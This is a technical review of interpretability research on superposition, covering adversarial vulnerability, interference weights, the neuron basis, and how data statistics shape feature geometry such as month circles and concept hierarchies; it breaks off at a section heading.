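An adversarial example is an input with a small change, often invisible to people, that makes a network give a wrong answer. Elhage and colleagues found in 2022 that their toy networks became more vulnerable to such changes as they stored more features per dimension, but they hesitated to say how much this explains adversarial examples in practice.

Gorton and Lewis (2025) develop this explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. The offset in the reading equation is large enough to absorb ordinary crosstalk, in which many contributions cancel, but an attacker can choose changes whose contributions all have the same sign. For example, suppose 100 features each have an overlap of 0.05 with a target feature, and the attacker raises each by 0.1. Each adds 0.005 to the target's reading, so together they add 0.5. With an offset of −0.3,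 the target reads 0.2 even though it is absent. If the changes had random signs, they would typically add only 0.05, and the ReLU would remove them.

Gorton and Lewis tested this in toy networks with 100 features in 20 dimensions. They varied how rare the features were, which changes how many the network stores, and attacked each network by changing inputs by up to 10% of their average length. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, except for a clear dip where features were arranged in opposite pairs. The reading equation may explain the dip, because in this arrangement each feature has only one overlapping partner for the attacker to use, and that partner can't make an absent feature look present.

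Networks trained on adversarial examples to make them robust stored fewer features per dimension than ordinary networks, which had about twice as much average overlap. Some robust networks were less vulnerable than expected from their number of features, so the arrangement of the feature directions seems to matter as well as the number of features per dimension.

Robust networks may have less overlap as a by-product of dropping weak features. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, repeated the toy experiment with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. Networks trained on adversarial examples dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity tested, while ordinary training dropped none at the two highest levels. Elimadi attributes this partly to harmful overlaps, but the largest change an attack could make to the input was also several times larger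 than any weak feature's strength. An attack could therefore overwhelm those features even if their directions were orthogonal.

Gorton and Lewis could not directly measure or change overlap in ResNet18, a real image classifier. SAEs reconstructed the activations of robust versions more accurately, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. A strong attack also raised the average number of active SAE features in the last group of layers from 126 to 351, while a simpler attack raised it only to 128. Both findings fit their explanation, but neither rules out causes other than overlap.

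*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) predicts which changes an attack should make. The network it studies receives evidence for several classes, compresses it into fewer dimensions and picks the class with the most evidence. To turn class s into class t, the best attack changes the evidence for each class c in proportion to w_c·(w_t − w_s), where w_c is the direction that represents class c. The attack therefore also changes the evidence for unrelated classes whose directions overlap with those of s or t.

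Attacks found by a standard search had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with this prediction for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. A close match is expected in a linear network because the prediction follows from the weights. The control is more informative. When there were as many dimensions as classes, the directions became orthogonal and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

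Attacks also worked on other networks when the angles between features were similar. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different random seeds, and correlations in the training data determined how similar the networks' geometry was. The share of attacks that carried over rose from 5% when the data were uncorrelated and the angles varied freely to 98% when strong correlations made the angles nearly identical.

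They then trained vision transformers to classify photographs, with a narrow layer before the final classification. They compared each successful attack's effect on the scores of the uninvolved classes with the effect predicted from the angles between class directions. With ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. The 0.89 is partly a result of the set-up, since all ten scores are computed from the same two numbers. But the correlation also rose from 0.14 to 0.79 in networks without a narrow layer, as stronger weight decay reduced the effective number of dimensions of the activations from 29 to 6.

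Attacks still succeeded in the ten-dimensional case, where overlap explained little of their structure. Stevinson and colleagues therefore claim that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability.

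## Do large weights between features mark real circuits?

The virtual weight between two features is the dot product of one feature's write direction and the other's read direction. Unlike a cosine, it depends on which feature comes first and stays the same when the coordinates change. These properties suggest a simple way to look for a network's circuits, the sets of connected features that together perform some task, by computing the virtual weights between all features and keeping the large ones. This method also keeps many weights that belong to no circuit and exist only because the features share a small space.

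### Superposed features have superposed weights

Suppose a network should copy each of three features, A, B and C, through a space with only two dimensions. The ideal weights are 1 from each feature to itself and 0 between different features. If the three write directions are 120 degrees apart and the network reads each feature along its own write direction, the virtual weights are:

| | From A | From B | From C |
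|---|---|---|---|
| To A | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| To B | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| To C | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

No choice of directions can turn all six −0.5s into zeros and keep the 1s. A table of weights that passes through d dimensions has rank at most d, and the table with those zeros would have rank 3, so it needs at least three dimensions. For example, turning B's write direction until B no longer affects A also changes B's effect on C.

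In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call this weight superposition. They treated the toy network from 2022 as a circuit that copies each feature to itself. Their version had 100 features in 20 dimensions, with each feature active on 2% of inputs. The copying task needs 100 of the 10,000 virtual weights. If every feature's direction had length 1, the other 9,900 weights would have a typical size of at least 0.2, however well training arranged the directions.

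### Two definitions of interference

There are at least two ways to decide which weights are interference. One is to measure how far the observed weights differ from the ideal weights that a larger model would learn if it had a separate parameter for every pair of features. Another is to remove a single virtual weight and measure the change in the loss, the quantity that training minimises. The weight counts as interference if the loss falls or stays the same.

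The two definitions can disagree. Suppose the ideal weight is 1, the observed weight is 0.7, and removing the observed weight raises the loss. The observed weight then contains −0.3 of interference under the definition that compares it with the ideal, but is entirely real under the definition based on the loss.

Both definitions take a lot of computation to apply. Ten million features form 100 trillion ordered pairs, and the definitions require either training a weight for each pair or ablating each one. Olah and colleagues therefore tested substitutes that need less computation, such as a weight's size and its average contribution. Some of these found the weights that most affect the loss fairly well, but were less good at finding every real weight.

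Training a second network with a different random seed provides another clue. When Olah and colleagues compared two partly trained networks, the weights from each feature to itself were clearly positive in both, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. After full training, the real weights agreed perfectly and the interference weights still differed. This test could fail when features are strongly correlated, as in some of Stevinson and colleagues' networks, because the angles and much of the interference would then recur across seeds.

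In the copying network, the real weights are also the largest, so a size threshold would find most of them. Olah and colleagues also trained a network with 128 features in 16 dimensions to imitate a more complicated circuit. Its real and interference weights covered overlapping ranges, so a threshold could not cleanly separate them. In another network, the features came in two groups of 100, and features from different groups were never active on the same input. The weights between the groups still varied more than those within a group, and some were very large and negative, making them among the strongest in the network.

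Language models show a similar pattern. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, many virtual weights connected features that were never active together in millions of tokens. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) acknowledge in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that Ameisen and colleagues attributed these weights to interference without further evidence. A lack of co-activation isn't enough to show interference, because the weight itself can cause it. If C would reach strength 1 without A, and A adds −2 to C's input, then the weight between them keeps them from being active together. Telling this case apart from interference requires measuring what happens when the weight is removed.

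### Every connection in a small transformer

Turner, Wu and Batson made such measurements in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and a residual stream of 256 dimensions, trained on English text and code. They used a transcoder to describe its MLP with 4,096 features, then calculated all of the virtual weights, about 331 million, between tokens, positions, features and output scores. Because the model has no normalisation, these weights plus a correction for the transcoder's errors reproduce the model's outputs exactly.

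They measured two properties of each weight. *Effectiveness* is the size of the weight's effect on the model's predictions, estimated as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions with and without it. For a weight w from a source with strength s to the score of token j, this is:

effectiveness = ½ w² × average of s² pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)

Here pⱼ is the probability the model gives to token j. A large weight has little effect if it raises the score of a token that is very unlikely whenever the source is active. For example, suppose a source has strength 1 whenever it is active. On each input where it is active, a weight of 2 to a token with probability 0.0001 has an effectiveness of 0.0002, while a weight of 1 to a token with probability 0.3 has an effectiveness of 0.105, about 500 times as much.

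*Helpfulness* is the average rise in the loss when a weight is removed, so it is negative for harmful weights. A weight usually helps on some tokens and hurts on others, which can make even the sign of its helpfulness hard to determine. So Turner and colleagues used a billion tokens for their random samples of weights.

The main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", which the model splits into several tokens. After "IN", the model correctly predicts "E". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" to any output score is the one for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Raising the score of "utions" after "IN" can only take probability away from the correct token, so this weight increases the loss whenever it has any effect.

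The model still predicts "E" because other contributions outweigh the mistake. The direct path from the token and its position scores " Mrs" highest, attention scores "ely" highest, and the MLP scores "ATION" highest, but only "E" gets a fairly high score from all three. The weight to "utions" is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues ranked the weights by effectiveness instead of size, "T" came first and "E" second, and the other top tokens were also plausible capitalised endings.

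This is strong evidence that a trained transformer can contain a large weight with no useful function. The weight connects one token to another token's score, so an error in identifying features can't explain it. But the model was very small, and its loss was still falling when training stopped, so longer training might have reduced some of the harmful weights.

### Size, effect and usefulness

Large weights aren't always interference. One transcoder feature responds to Chinese text. Its largest weights, which are also among its most helpful, raise the scores of an East Asian full stop and of the bytes that begin Chinese characters. Its strongest negative weights suppress tokens such as " European" and " fran", which makes sense for Chinese text. Ranking the weights by effectiveness instead of size hardly changes the list.

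By contrast, a feature for word endings in French and other European languages has its largest weights to tokens in Arabic script. Ranking by effectiveness moves these weights down, but harmful weights remain among the helpful ones near the top. Across the model, helpful and harmful weights occur at every size, so no size threshold separates them.

A large weight can also mislead when another path cancels it. One feature is active mainly on line breaks in code, but its largest positive inputs come from token positions. Someone who read only those weights would conclude that the feature tracks position. However, the same positions also reach the feature through attention, with nearly the opposite effect, and the two contributions sum to a roughly constant amount. The useful signal is what attention collects from earlier code. Attention collects a similar amount on spaces and tabs, but strong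 negative weights from those tokens usually keep the feature off.

To look beyond single examples, Turner and colleagues estimated the helpfulness of 1,111 weights spread over the whole range of effectiveness. The least effective weights had almost no influence on the loss. Helpful and harmful weights were mixed in the middle of the range, and only helpful ones appeared at the top. In each family of connections, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Training would be expected to produce this pattern, because it corrects harmful weights much more strongly when they have a large effect on the loss than when they have a tiny one.

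### How many weights can be removed?

If most virtual weights were interference, removing them might leave a circuit small enough to read. Turner and colleagues removed the weights with the lowest effectiveness first and measured the loss on new text. The full model's loss was 3.38 nats (units based on the natural logarithm) per token, compared with 8.32 for uniform guessing.

| Share of virtual weights removed | Rise in loss (nats) |
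|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.01 |
| 85% | 0.07 |

Removing the smallest weights first worked much worse. But even with 85% of its weights removed, the model has about 50 million left, roughly 17 times the number of parameters in the original. When Turner and colleagues kept only 1% of the weights, close to the original number of parameters, the model performed much worse.

A better measure than effectiveness probably wouldn't solve this. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness, nearly 13% had no effect, and about 40% were harmful on average. The 47.6% overstates how many weights clearly belong to a circuit, because noise alone would make about half of the estimates positive. But tens of percent remained helpful when Turner and colleagues counted only weights whose 95% confidence interval excluded zero.

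In the sample, the positive effects added up to about 13 times the negative ones. The helpful weights differ greatly in importance. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of the weights, still about 8 million, would account for 90% of the total positive effect, and 13.6% would account for 99%. They assume that the effects of removing single weights add up, which may not hold when millions are removed together. For example, if two weights cancel each other, removing either one may have a large effect while removing both changes little.

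Removing a virtual weight also differs from removing one of the model's own parameters. Each virtual weight is a product of the model's matrices, and changing an entry in one of them changes many virtual weights. The connection from "IN" to "utions" therefore can't simply be deleted while everything else stays as it is.

### Would single neurons be a better basis?

Turner and colleagues suspect that their choice of units is the problem, and that the same model could have far fewer important connections when described in different units. The network's own neurons are one candidate. Each MLP neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream, so finding its write direction doesn't require training a transcoder.

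Researchers had largely given up on neurons because many respond to seemingly unrelated inputs. Anthropic (2023) cited a neuron in an image classifier that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead. Several studies in 2026 reconsidered neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons describe a model as sparsely as SAE features do, and traced circuits through the neurons.

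In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata goes further, arguing that neurons mostly combine related concepts and that the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape that both pictures share. A preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Roughly 90% of these halves had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained.

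These percentages depend on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". The links are easy to follow once explained, but another researcher could count these as several jobs. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose.

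In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), written in an Anthropic fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap examined what neurons add to a model's output, a test that depends less on explaining why a neuron activates. They checked their conclusions by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates on questions about a password-cracking tool and about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it raises the score of "John", as in John the Ripper and the apostle John, so its contribution has a single meaning even though the inputs are unrelated. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

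Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. This makes its write direction easier to interpret, because later layers that read it will tend to treat it similarly. The finding doesn't show which later layers use it.

Neurons also appear to be sparse on any given input. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations each time Qwen3.6-35B-A3B ran, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. They also found that most neurons have one dominant function, though some mix unrelated ones. But the neurons they kept active varied with the input, so a model can use few neurons at a time and still need a great many connections overall. Turner and colleagues, by contrast, removed the same virtual weights on every input.

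None of these results measures how many connections between neurons are helpful, and there is good reason to expect interference among them. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons and a residual stream of 1,600 dimensions, or 192 neurons per dimension. Even if every neuron had exactly one meaning, their write directions could not all be orthogonal, and the virtual weights between them would still pass through those dimensions. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, similarly expects superposition in the residual stream, where the need for space is greater, but not in the neurons, partly because having it everywhere would create too much noise.

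Clean neurons would also leave most of the small transformer's virtual weights unchanged. About 210 million of its 331 million weights connect tokens and positions to each other or to output scores without passing through the MLP. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is one of them. Turner and colleagues suggest that grouping tokens, for example by language or part of speech, might help. A single rule that capitalised word fragments tend to precede other capitalised fragments could then replace many separate weights between tokens.

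### Training with sparse weights

Another approach is to prevent interference during training by forcing most of the model's weights to be zero. This can also make many virtual weights exactly zero. Suppose a neuron writes to only 5 of 1,000 coordinates in the residual stream, and a later neuron reads from only 5. If both sets are random, about 97.5% of such pairs share no coordinate and so have no direct connection.

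Turner and colleagues describe work in which Gao and others trained transformers with sparse weights, then pruned them to find a small circuit for each task. Sparser weights made the circuits easier to understand but the models less capable, although larger models balanced the two better. A related method leaves the language model unchanged and trains transcoders in which each feature can depend on only a few earlier ones.

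Neither method guarantees that the remaining connections explain the original computation. When Drori repeated the experiment with weight-sparse transformers, some of the pruned circuits were small and easy to interpret but unfaithful, meaning that they did the task differently from the full model.

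## How much of the geometry comes from data statistics?

Packing many features into a small space forces some of them to overlap, and which ones overlap depends largely on the training data. Concepts that tend to appear together are often represented by similar directions, and regular patterns of co-occurrence can produce circles, lines and trees, even in models that don't use these shapes in later computation.

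### Word embeddings as compressed tables

Word2vec, a widely used method for learning word embeddings, gives each word two vectors: w for the word itself and c for its appearances as a neighbour of other words. Training raises w·c for pairs of words that occur near each other in the text and lowers it for pairs drawn at random. In 2014, Levy and Goldberg worked out in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* where these two pressures balance:

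w·c = log [P(w, c) / (P(w)P(c))] − log k

Here P(w, c) is the share of neighbouring pairs that consist of these two words, P(w) and P(c) are the words' frequencies, and k is the number of random pairs per real pair. The first term is the pointwise mutual information (PMI). If two words each have a frequency of 1%, chance would produce the pair 0.01% of the time. If the pair makes up 0.1% of all pairs, the ratio is 10 and the PMI is 2.3.

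The formula is exact only if the vectors have enough dimensions to reproduce the whole table of word pairs. With fewer dimensions, training finds an approximation that is most accurate for frequent pairs. Word embeddings of this kind are therefore compressed tables of co-occurrences.

The formula fixes the products of word vectors with context vectors, but a change of coordinates could still alter the angles between word vectors, as it could for write directions. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) rules this out by assuming that the word vectors start with the same spread as the context vectors in every direction. Gradient descent preserves this balance, so the table determines the angles.

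### Why compression makes related features overlap

A small example shows why compression can favour overlap. Suppose features A and B always appear together, and a network has to store both in one dimension and reconstruct them without a ReLU. If each feature writes 0.71 (1/√2) along that dimension and the network reads each one back with the same weight, both reconstructions are 0.5A + 0.5B. When both features are active with value 1, both reconstructions correctly equal 1, although half of each value is crosstalk from the other feature. An error would appear only if one feature occurred without the other, because both reconstructions would then equal 0.5.

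The general case is a linear autoencoder that compresses the features f to Wf and reconstructs them as WᵀWf, plus an offset for their averages. The squared error is lowest when WᵀW projects onto the top principal components, the combinations of features that vary the most. For two features with variance 1 and correlation c, the components are their sum, with a variance proportional to 1 + c, and their difference, with a variance proportional to 1 − c. A network with one dimension keeps the sum if c is positive, which gives the two write directions a cosine of 1, and the difference if c is negative, which gives them a cosine of −1.

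In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) call this helpful crosstalk constructive interference. They show that if the retained components capture all of the variation, feature i receives crosstalk of exactly (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)fᵢ, the part of the signal that its own shortened vector leaves out. This solution also needs smaller weights. Its total squared weight equals the number of dimensions, while storing every feature at full length and filtering the crosstalk with a ReLU requires a total roughly equal to the number of features. Weight decay therefore favours constructive interference, especially when there are far fewer dimensions than features.

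### Wikipedia in a small autoencoder

Prieto and colleagues first trained small networks on 12 artificial features with cyclic correlations, like those between months. The networks had the same design as the 2022 toy model, with a ReLU at the output. Networks with fewer than six dimensions arranged the features in a circle, as linear networks did. Those with six to ten dimensions arranged them in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and those with 12 made them all orthogonal. The correlations were the same every time, so the data alone didn't determine the geometry.

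They then used real text from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For each stretch of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, they recorded which of the 10,000 most frequent words appeared, leaving out prepositions and other very common words. This gave about 1.6 million training samples, each a list of 10,000 zeros and ones. The features are the words themselves, so nobody had to guess what the network represents.

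In these data, January appears more often with February and December than with August. The months form a circle when plotted along the two main components of the data, and so do the 12 directions that a network with 1,000 dimensions learned for them. Although no two of these directions were orthogonal, a linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, where 1 is perfect, so no ReLU was needed to separate them.

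Seasonal words such as "Christmas" and "summer" pointed towards the months they occur with. When "December" and "Christmas" were both present, "December" raised the reading of "Christmas" towards its correct value of 1. When all twelve months were present without "Christmas", their contributions to its reading nearly cancelled, which prevented a false positive.

Words about the Beatles depended even more on context. The network could hardly reconstruct "Beatles" when it was the only word in the input, but reached an R² above 0.5 on normal text. In 81% of validation samples containing "Beatles", the reconstruction was better than for the word alone. The ReLU and a negative offset still mattered because they keep the output for "Beatles" at zero when related words appear without it. A feature can thus benefit from some crosstalk while the network filters out the rest.

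The amount of structure varied with network size and weight decay. With 200 dimensions, words formed clear clusters such as sports, verbs and proper names. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. Different groups of words lost their structure at different sizes. At one size, the months were already close to orthogonal while the Roman numerals still lay in order.

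A network can give a word a meaningful position without representing it well. Words with an R² below 0.3 still fell into sensible clusters, because the network had placed them along directions they share with related words while storing little about each word. Someone who looked only at the clusters could easily overestimate how well the network distinguishes between words.

The clusters also appeared in a second collection of web text, with a circle of weekdays, and in a small transformer trained to report which words had occurred so far. All of these networks had to reproduce words from their input, a much simpler task than predicting text. The autoencoders also read each word along the same direction they use to write it, so a circle that comes from data statistics still affects their output. A language model need not read that way, so the same circle might have no effect there.

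### Circles and lines from symmetry

Karkada and colleagues derived these shapes mathematically. A case with four words shows the idea. Suppose the names of the seasons have the following associations, as measured by something like PMI:

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Spring | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Summer | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Autumn | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |

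The strongest component of this table, with an eigenvalue of 1.9, has the same value for all four words. The next two, with eigenvalues of 0.9 each, contrast winter with summer and spring with autumn. If we use these two as coordinates and ignore scale, winter lies at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1). The seasons form a circle in calendar order, although the table contains only the strength of association between each pair of words.

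The general theorem assumes that the association between two words depends only on how far apart they are in the cycle, so January and March are as closely associated as June and August. Each row of the table of associations is then a shifted copy of the row above. The components of such a table are always sine and cosine waves, so each word's coordinates are the values of these waves at its position. If association falls off exponentially with distance, the slowest waves have the largest amplitudes. The first two coordinates then place the words on a circle, and the faster waves add ripples in further dimensions.

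A second theorem covers sequences that have ends, such as years, and predicts an open curve instead of a loop. Another theorem explains why linear probes can often read a year or a location from activations. A probe can add up waves to approximate the position, just as a Fourier series approximates a straight line, and its error falls as it uses more waves. A model may therefore have a timeline that a probe can read simply because nearby years occur in similar texts.

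Karkada and colleagues compared these predictions with embeddings of 25,000 words from Wikipedia and with activations in Gemma 2 2B, a language model. Months formed a circle and years a rippled curve in both. For US states, the main components varied slowly across the map, as predicted. The comparison is mostly of shapes, since the theory usually gets the overall scale of the components wrong. Some of the deviations have explanations in the data. The curve of years has kinks at the two world wars, which many Wikipedia articles cover, and "May" is out of place in the word embeddings because the word has other meanings. Gemma can use context to tell these meanings apart, but the theory doesn't cover this use of context.

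Karkada and colleagues set every month–month association in the Wikipedia table to zero, as if the months occurred together no more often than chance. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months in a circle in the right order. Words such as "ski" and "beach" are also seasonal, so each month's associations with them reveal its place in the year. Adding ten strongly seasonal words to the twelve months was enough to recover the order, but adding the number words from "one" to "seventeen" was not.

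Two features can overlap because of what they share with many other features, even if the two are not especially likely to occur together. This makes it harder to explain the angle between them by their co-activation alone.

### Trees from the same kind of table

The numbers in the season table can also produce a hierarchy. Suppose "flower" and "tree" have an association of 0.4, "bird" and "fish" also have 0.4, and every plant–animal pair has 0.1. The strongest component is the one all four words share. The next separates plants from animals and has an eigenvalue of 1.2. The last two separate "flower" from "tree" and "bird" from "fish", with an eigenvalue of 0.6 each. Broad distinctions have larger eigenvalues than finer ones whenever closely related words occur together more often than distantly related ones.

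Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, proved a general version of this for symmetric trees. Using "is a" relations from the dictionary database WordNet, such as an owl being a bird, they confirmed that words closer together in WordNet co-occur more often on average. The predicted order of splits appeared in word2vec embeddings and in the vectors that Gemma 2B uses to score output words. They concluded that hierarchical geometry needs no mechanism specific to hierarchies.

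Geometry also follows looser associations. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, built directions in Llama models for 32 scales, such as soft–hard and beautiful–ugly. In a survey, 1,750 people in the US rated words on the same scales. The cosines between the directions closely tracked the correlations between people's ratings. This suggests that the angles reflect associations common among people, which a model could pick up from text. The comparison can't show what the model does with these associations.

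### What next-word prediction adds

Language models predict the next word instead of counting neighbours, but similar arguments apply. Jiang and colleagues, whose work on gradient descent came up earlier, also prove when concepts should have linear and orthogonal directions. In their simplified model of text, each word corresponds to one combination of yes-or-no concepts, and each context settles some concepts and leaves others open. As in a real language model, the vector λ for a context and the vectors γ for words determine the odds of one word against another:

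(γ_queen − γ_king)·λ = log [P(queen) / P(king)]

Suppose that in every context that leaves gender open, the odds of "queen" against "king" equal those of "woman" against "man". Then the differences γ_queen − γ_king and γ_woman − γ_man have the same inner product with every such context vector. The two differences are therefore identical within the space those context vectors span, so gender has a single direction there. Real text rarely has such equal odds, but Jiang and colleagues show that gradient descent on a simplified part of the task makes the differences parallel even when the odds are unequal.

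Orthogonality follows from a similar step. If gender and language are unrelated, learning that a text is in French leaves the odds of "queen" against "king" unchanged. Let λ and λ′ be the context vectors before and after the language becomes clear. Then:

(γ_queen − γ_king)·(λ′ − λ) = 0

This sets a virtual weight, the product of gender's read direction and language's write direction, to zero. It implies a right angle between the two concepts' word-side directions only if each concept's word-side and context-side directions coincide. The proof also assumes that the model has learned the relevant probabilities exactly and that every combination of concepts can occur. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that real language models may not meet these conditions.

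Their simulations also showed that, with enough dimensions, concepts ended up nearly orthogonal whether or not they were statistically related. A right angle was therefore poor evidence that two concepts were independent, even in this idealised setting.

### Structure that the model may not use

These results support a general objection to studying activations on their own, which is that a decomposition can describe the activations accurately without describing the model's computation. Suppose a network takes two inputs, x and y, and processes them separately, but every pair in the data happens to lie on a spiral. The activations will then lie on a transformed spiral. A sparse autoencoder could divide this spiral into segments and give each one a feature, although no later layer treats the spiral as a unit.

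A decomposition can also use the wrong units. For example, a layer might represent blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, while later layers use colour and shape separately. An SAE can describe each object with one active feature, such as "red square", or with two, such as "red" and "square". Its training favours the single feature because that is sparser, even though the later layers use the two separate ones.

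Some directions in activation space may be by-products of a calculation. If ten ReLU neurons together approximate x², the output depends on only one direction in their ten-dimensional space. The activations also vary along other directions, and the activations alone don't show which one the output depends on. According to this objection, finding the features a model uses requires information about what later layers do.

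One reply is that activations are still a good place to start, because they contain the information that later layers use. An imperfect decomposition can also be useful. Someone who has found "red square" and "red circle" can combine their effects on later layers to learn the effect of "red". But the individual neurons contain the same information, so completeness alone can't justify a particular choice of features.

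Another reply is to use more of the network, for example by training transcoders or including gradients and weights. This helps with directions that no later layer uses, but it may not remove patterns that come from the data. If a layer only rotates the spiral, a transcoder could still find the spiral's segments in the layer's input and match them to the rotated segments in its output.

If an intervention that changes a pattern in the activations has the predicted effect on the output, the pattern isn't just a reflection of the data. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) applied this test to the circle of weekdays in Llama-3.1-8B. Earlier work had found that mentioning an early or late time of day moves a weekday's activation slightly towards the previous or next day, as if positions between the days represented hours.

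Gupta and colleagues confirmed the shift but found that it was small. Clock times moved the activations by at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days, and unrelated phrases such as "very rainy" moved them about as much as clock times did. The researchers then gave the model sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and steered the weekday's activation along the circle, but the predicted hour hardly changed. Steering by the same amount along the part of the early–late difference that lies outside the circle shifted the prediction by one to two hours, which rules out the possibility that the model was simply insensitive to changes of that size at that position.

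The model doesn't necessarily use the circle to calculate. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that the same model answers questions about months and weekdays with ordinary base-10 addition, although it represents both as circles. Data statistics also don't explain every circle. Prieto and colleagues also found circles in networks that learned modular addition from data without such correlations.

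A successful intervention doesn't show that researchers have found exactly the right direction. Directions close to each other have similar effects on later layers, so an intervention could succeed even if its direction mixes a feature the model uses with a pattern that exists only in the data.

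## Do orthogonal and hierarchical concept vectors show real structure?

Research methods, as well as word statistics, can produce a tree of concepts in activation space. Whitening pushes directions towards right angles, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can make one feature look like a special case of another. Both effects complicate the evidence that language models arrange categories and subcategories in a regular geometric pattern.

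### Categories as vectors

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, assign each category, such as "animal", a vector at the last layer of a language model. They use the causal inner product, which in practice means whitening the word vectors first. Adding the vector ℓ_animal to the activations must make animal words more likely without changing the odds between narrower categories, such as mammals and birds, or affecting any concept that can vary independently of the category, such as the language of the text.

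Every animal word therefore has the same inner product with ℓ_animal, because if "dog" had a larger one than "cat", adding ℓ_animal would raise the odds of "dog" relative to "cat". All other words have an inner product of zero with ℓ_animal, given a suitable origin. The length of ℓ_animal is then set so that the projection of any animal word onto it is ℓ_animal itself.

The main theorem concerns a category and one of its subcategories:

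ℓ_animal·(ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal) = 0

The difference ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal separates mammals from other animals. Adding ℓ_animal must not change the odds between those two groups, so ℓ_animal has to be orthogonal to this difference. By the same reasoning, ℓ_animal is orthogonal to ℓ_bird − ℓ_mammal.

For example, let ℓ_animal = (2, 0, 0), ℓ_mammal = (2, 1, 0) and ℓ_bird = (2, 0, 1). The step from animal to mammal is (0, 1, 0), which is orthogonal to ℓ_animal. But the vectors for animal and mammal have a cosine of 0.89, and those for mammal and bird have a cosine of 0.8. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that related categories have orthogonal vectors.

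A set of alternatives, such as mammal, bird and fish, corresponds to the shape whose corners are their vectors. Three alternatives give a triangle and four give a tetrahedron. Such shapes are called polytopes.

### The WordNet test

The theorem holds only if vectors with these properties exist. To find out whether they do, Park and colleagues tested 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, each with at least 50 words in Gemma-2B's vocabulary. They repeated the noun tests on LLaMA-3-8B and got similar results.

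They estimated each category's vector with a form of linear discriminant analysis, which finds a direction along which the category's words have similar projections. They fitted it to 70% of the words and tested it on the rest. The scaled projections were close to 1 for the held-out words and close to 0 for random words, as the theory predicts. The cosine between a category's vector and the step to its subcategory was also close to 0 throughout the hierarchy, though not when computed with the ordinary Euclidean inner product.

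They also calculated the effect of adding the contrast between plants and animals to the final activations. The log-odds of animal words against plant words rose by 5.13 on average, while those of reptile words against mammal words changed by an average of only −0.06. But the reptile–mammal change varied widely across word pairs, with a standard deviation of 1.22, so the odds for many pairs changed by a factor of three or more.

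### Nonsense categories and random vectors

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues ran the same analysis where they expected no such structure. They tested emotions, including opposites such as joy and sadness, and five nonsense categories, each made up of about 100 unrelated words such as "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". They also replaced Gemma's word vectors with random ones. The right angles appeared in all three cases, and the polytopes appeared for the nonsense categories and the random vectors.

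Any three points that don't lie on one line form a triangle, and any four that don't lie in one plane form a tetrahedron. In Gemma's 2,048 dimensions, a handful of vectors will almost never lie on one line or in one plane by chance, so the polytopes alone are not evidence of real structure. It would be informative, though, if words not used in the fit clustered near the corners.

The joy and sadness example is a weaker objection than it looks. The plot shows joy words in a plane spanned by the vectors for sadness and for emotions in general. It doesn't show the angle between joy and sadness, because it has no vector for joy. Opposite concepts also needn't have opposite vectors, since a text about feelings makes both "joyful" and "sad" more likely than an unrelated word like "carburettor".

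### What whitening guarantees

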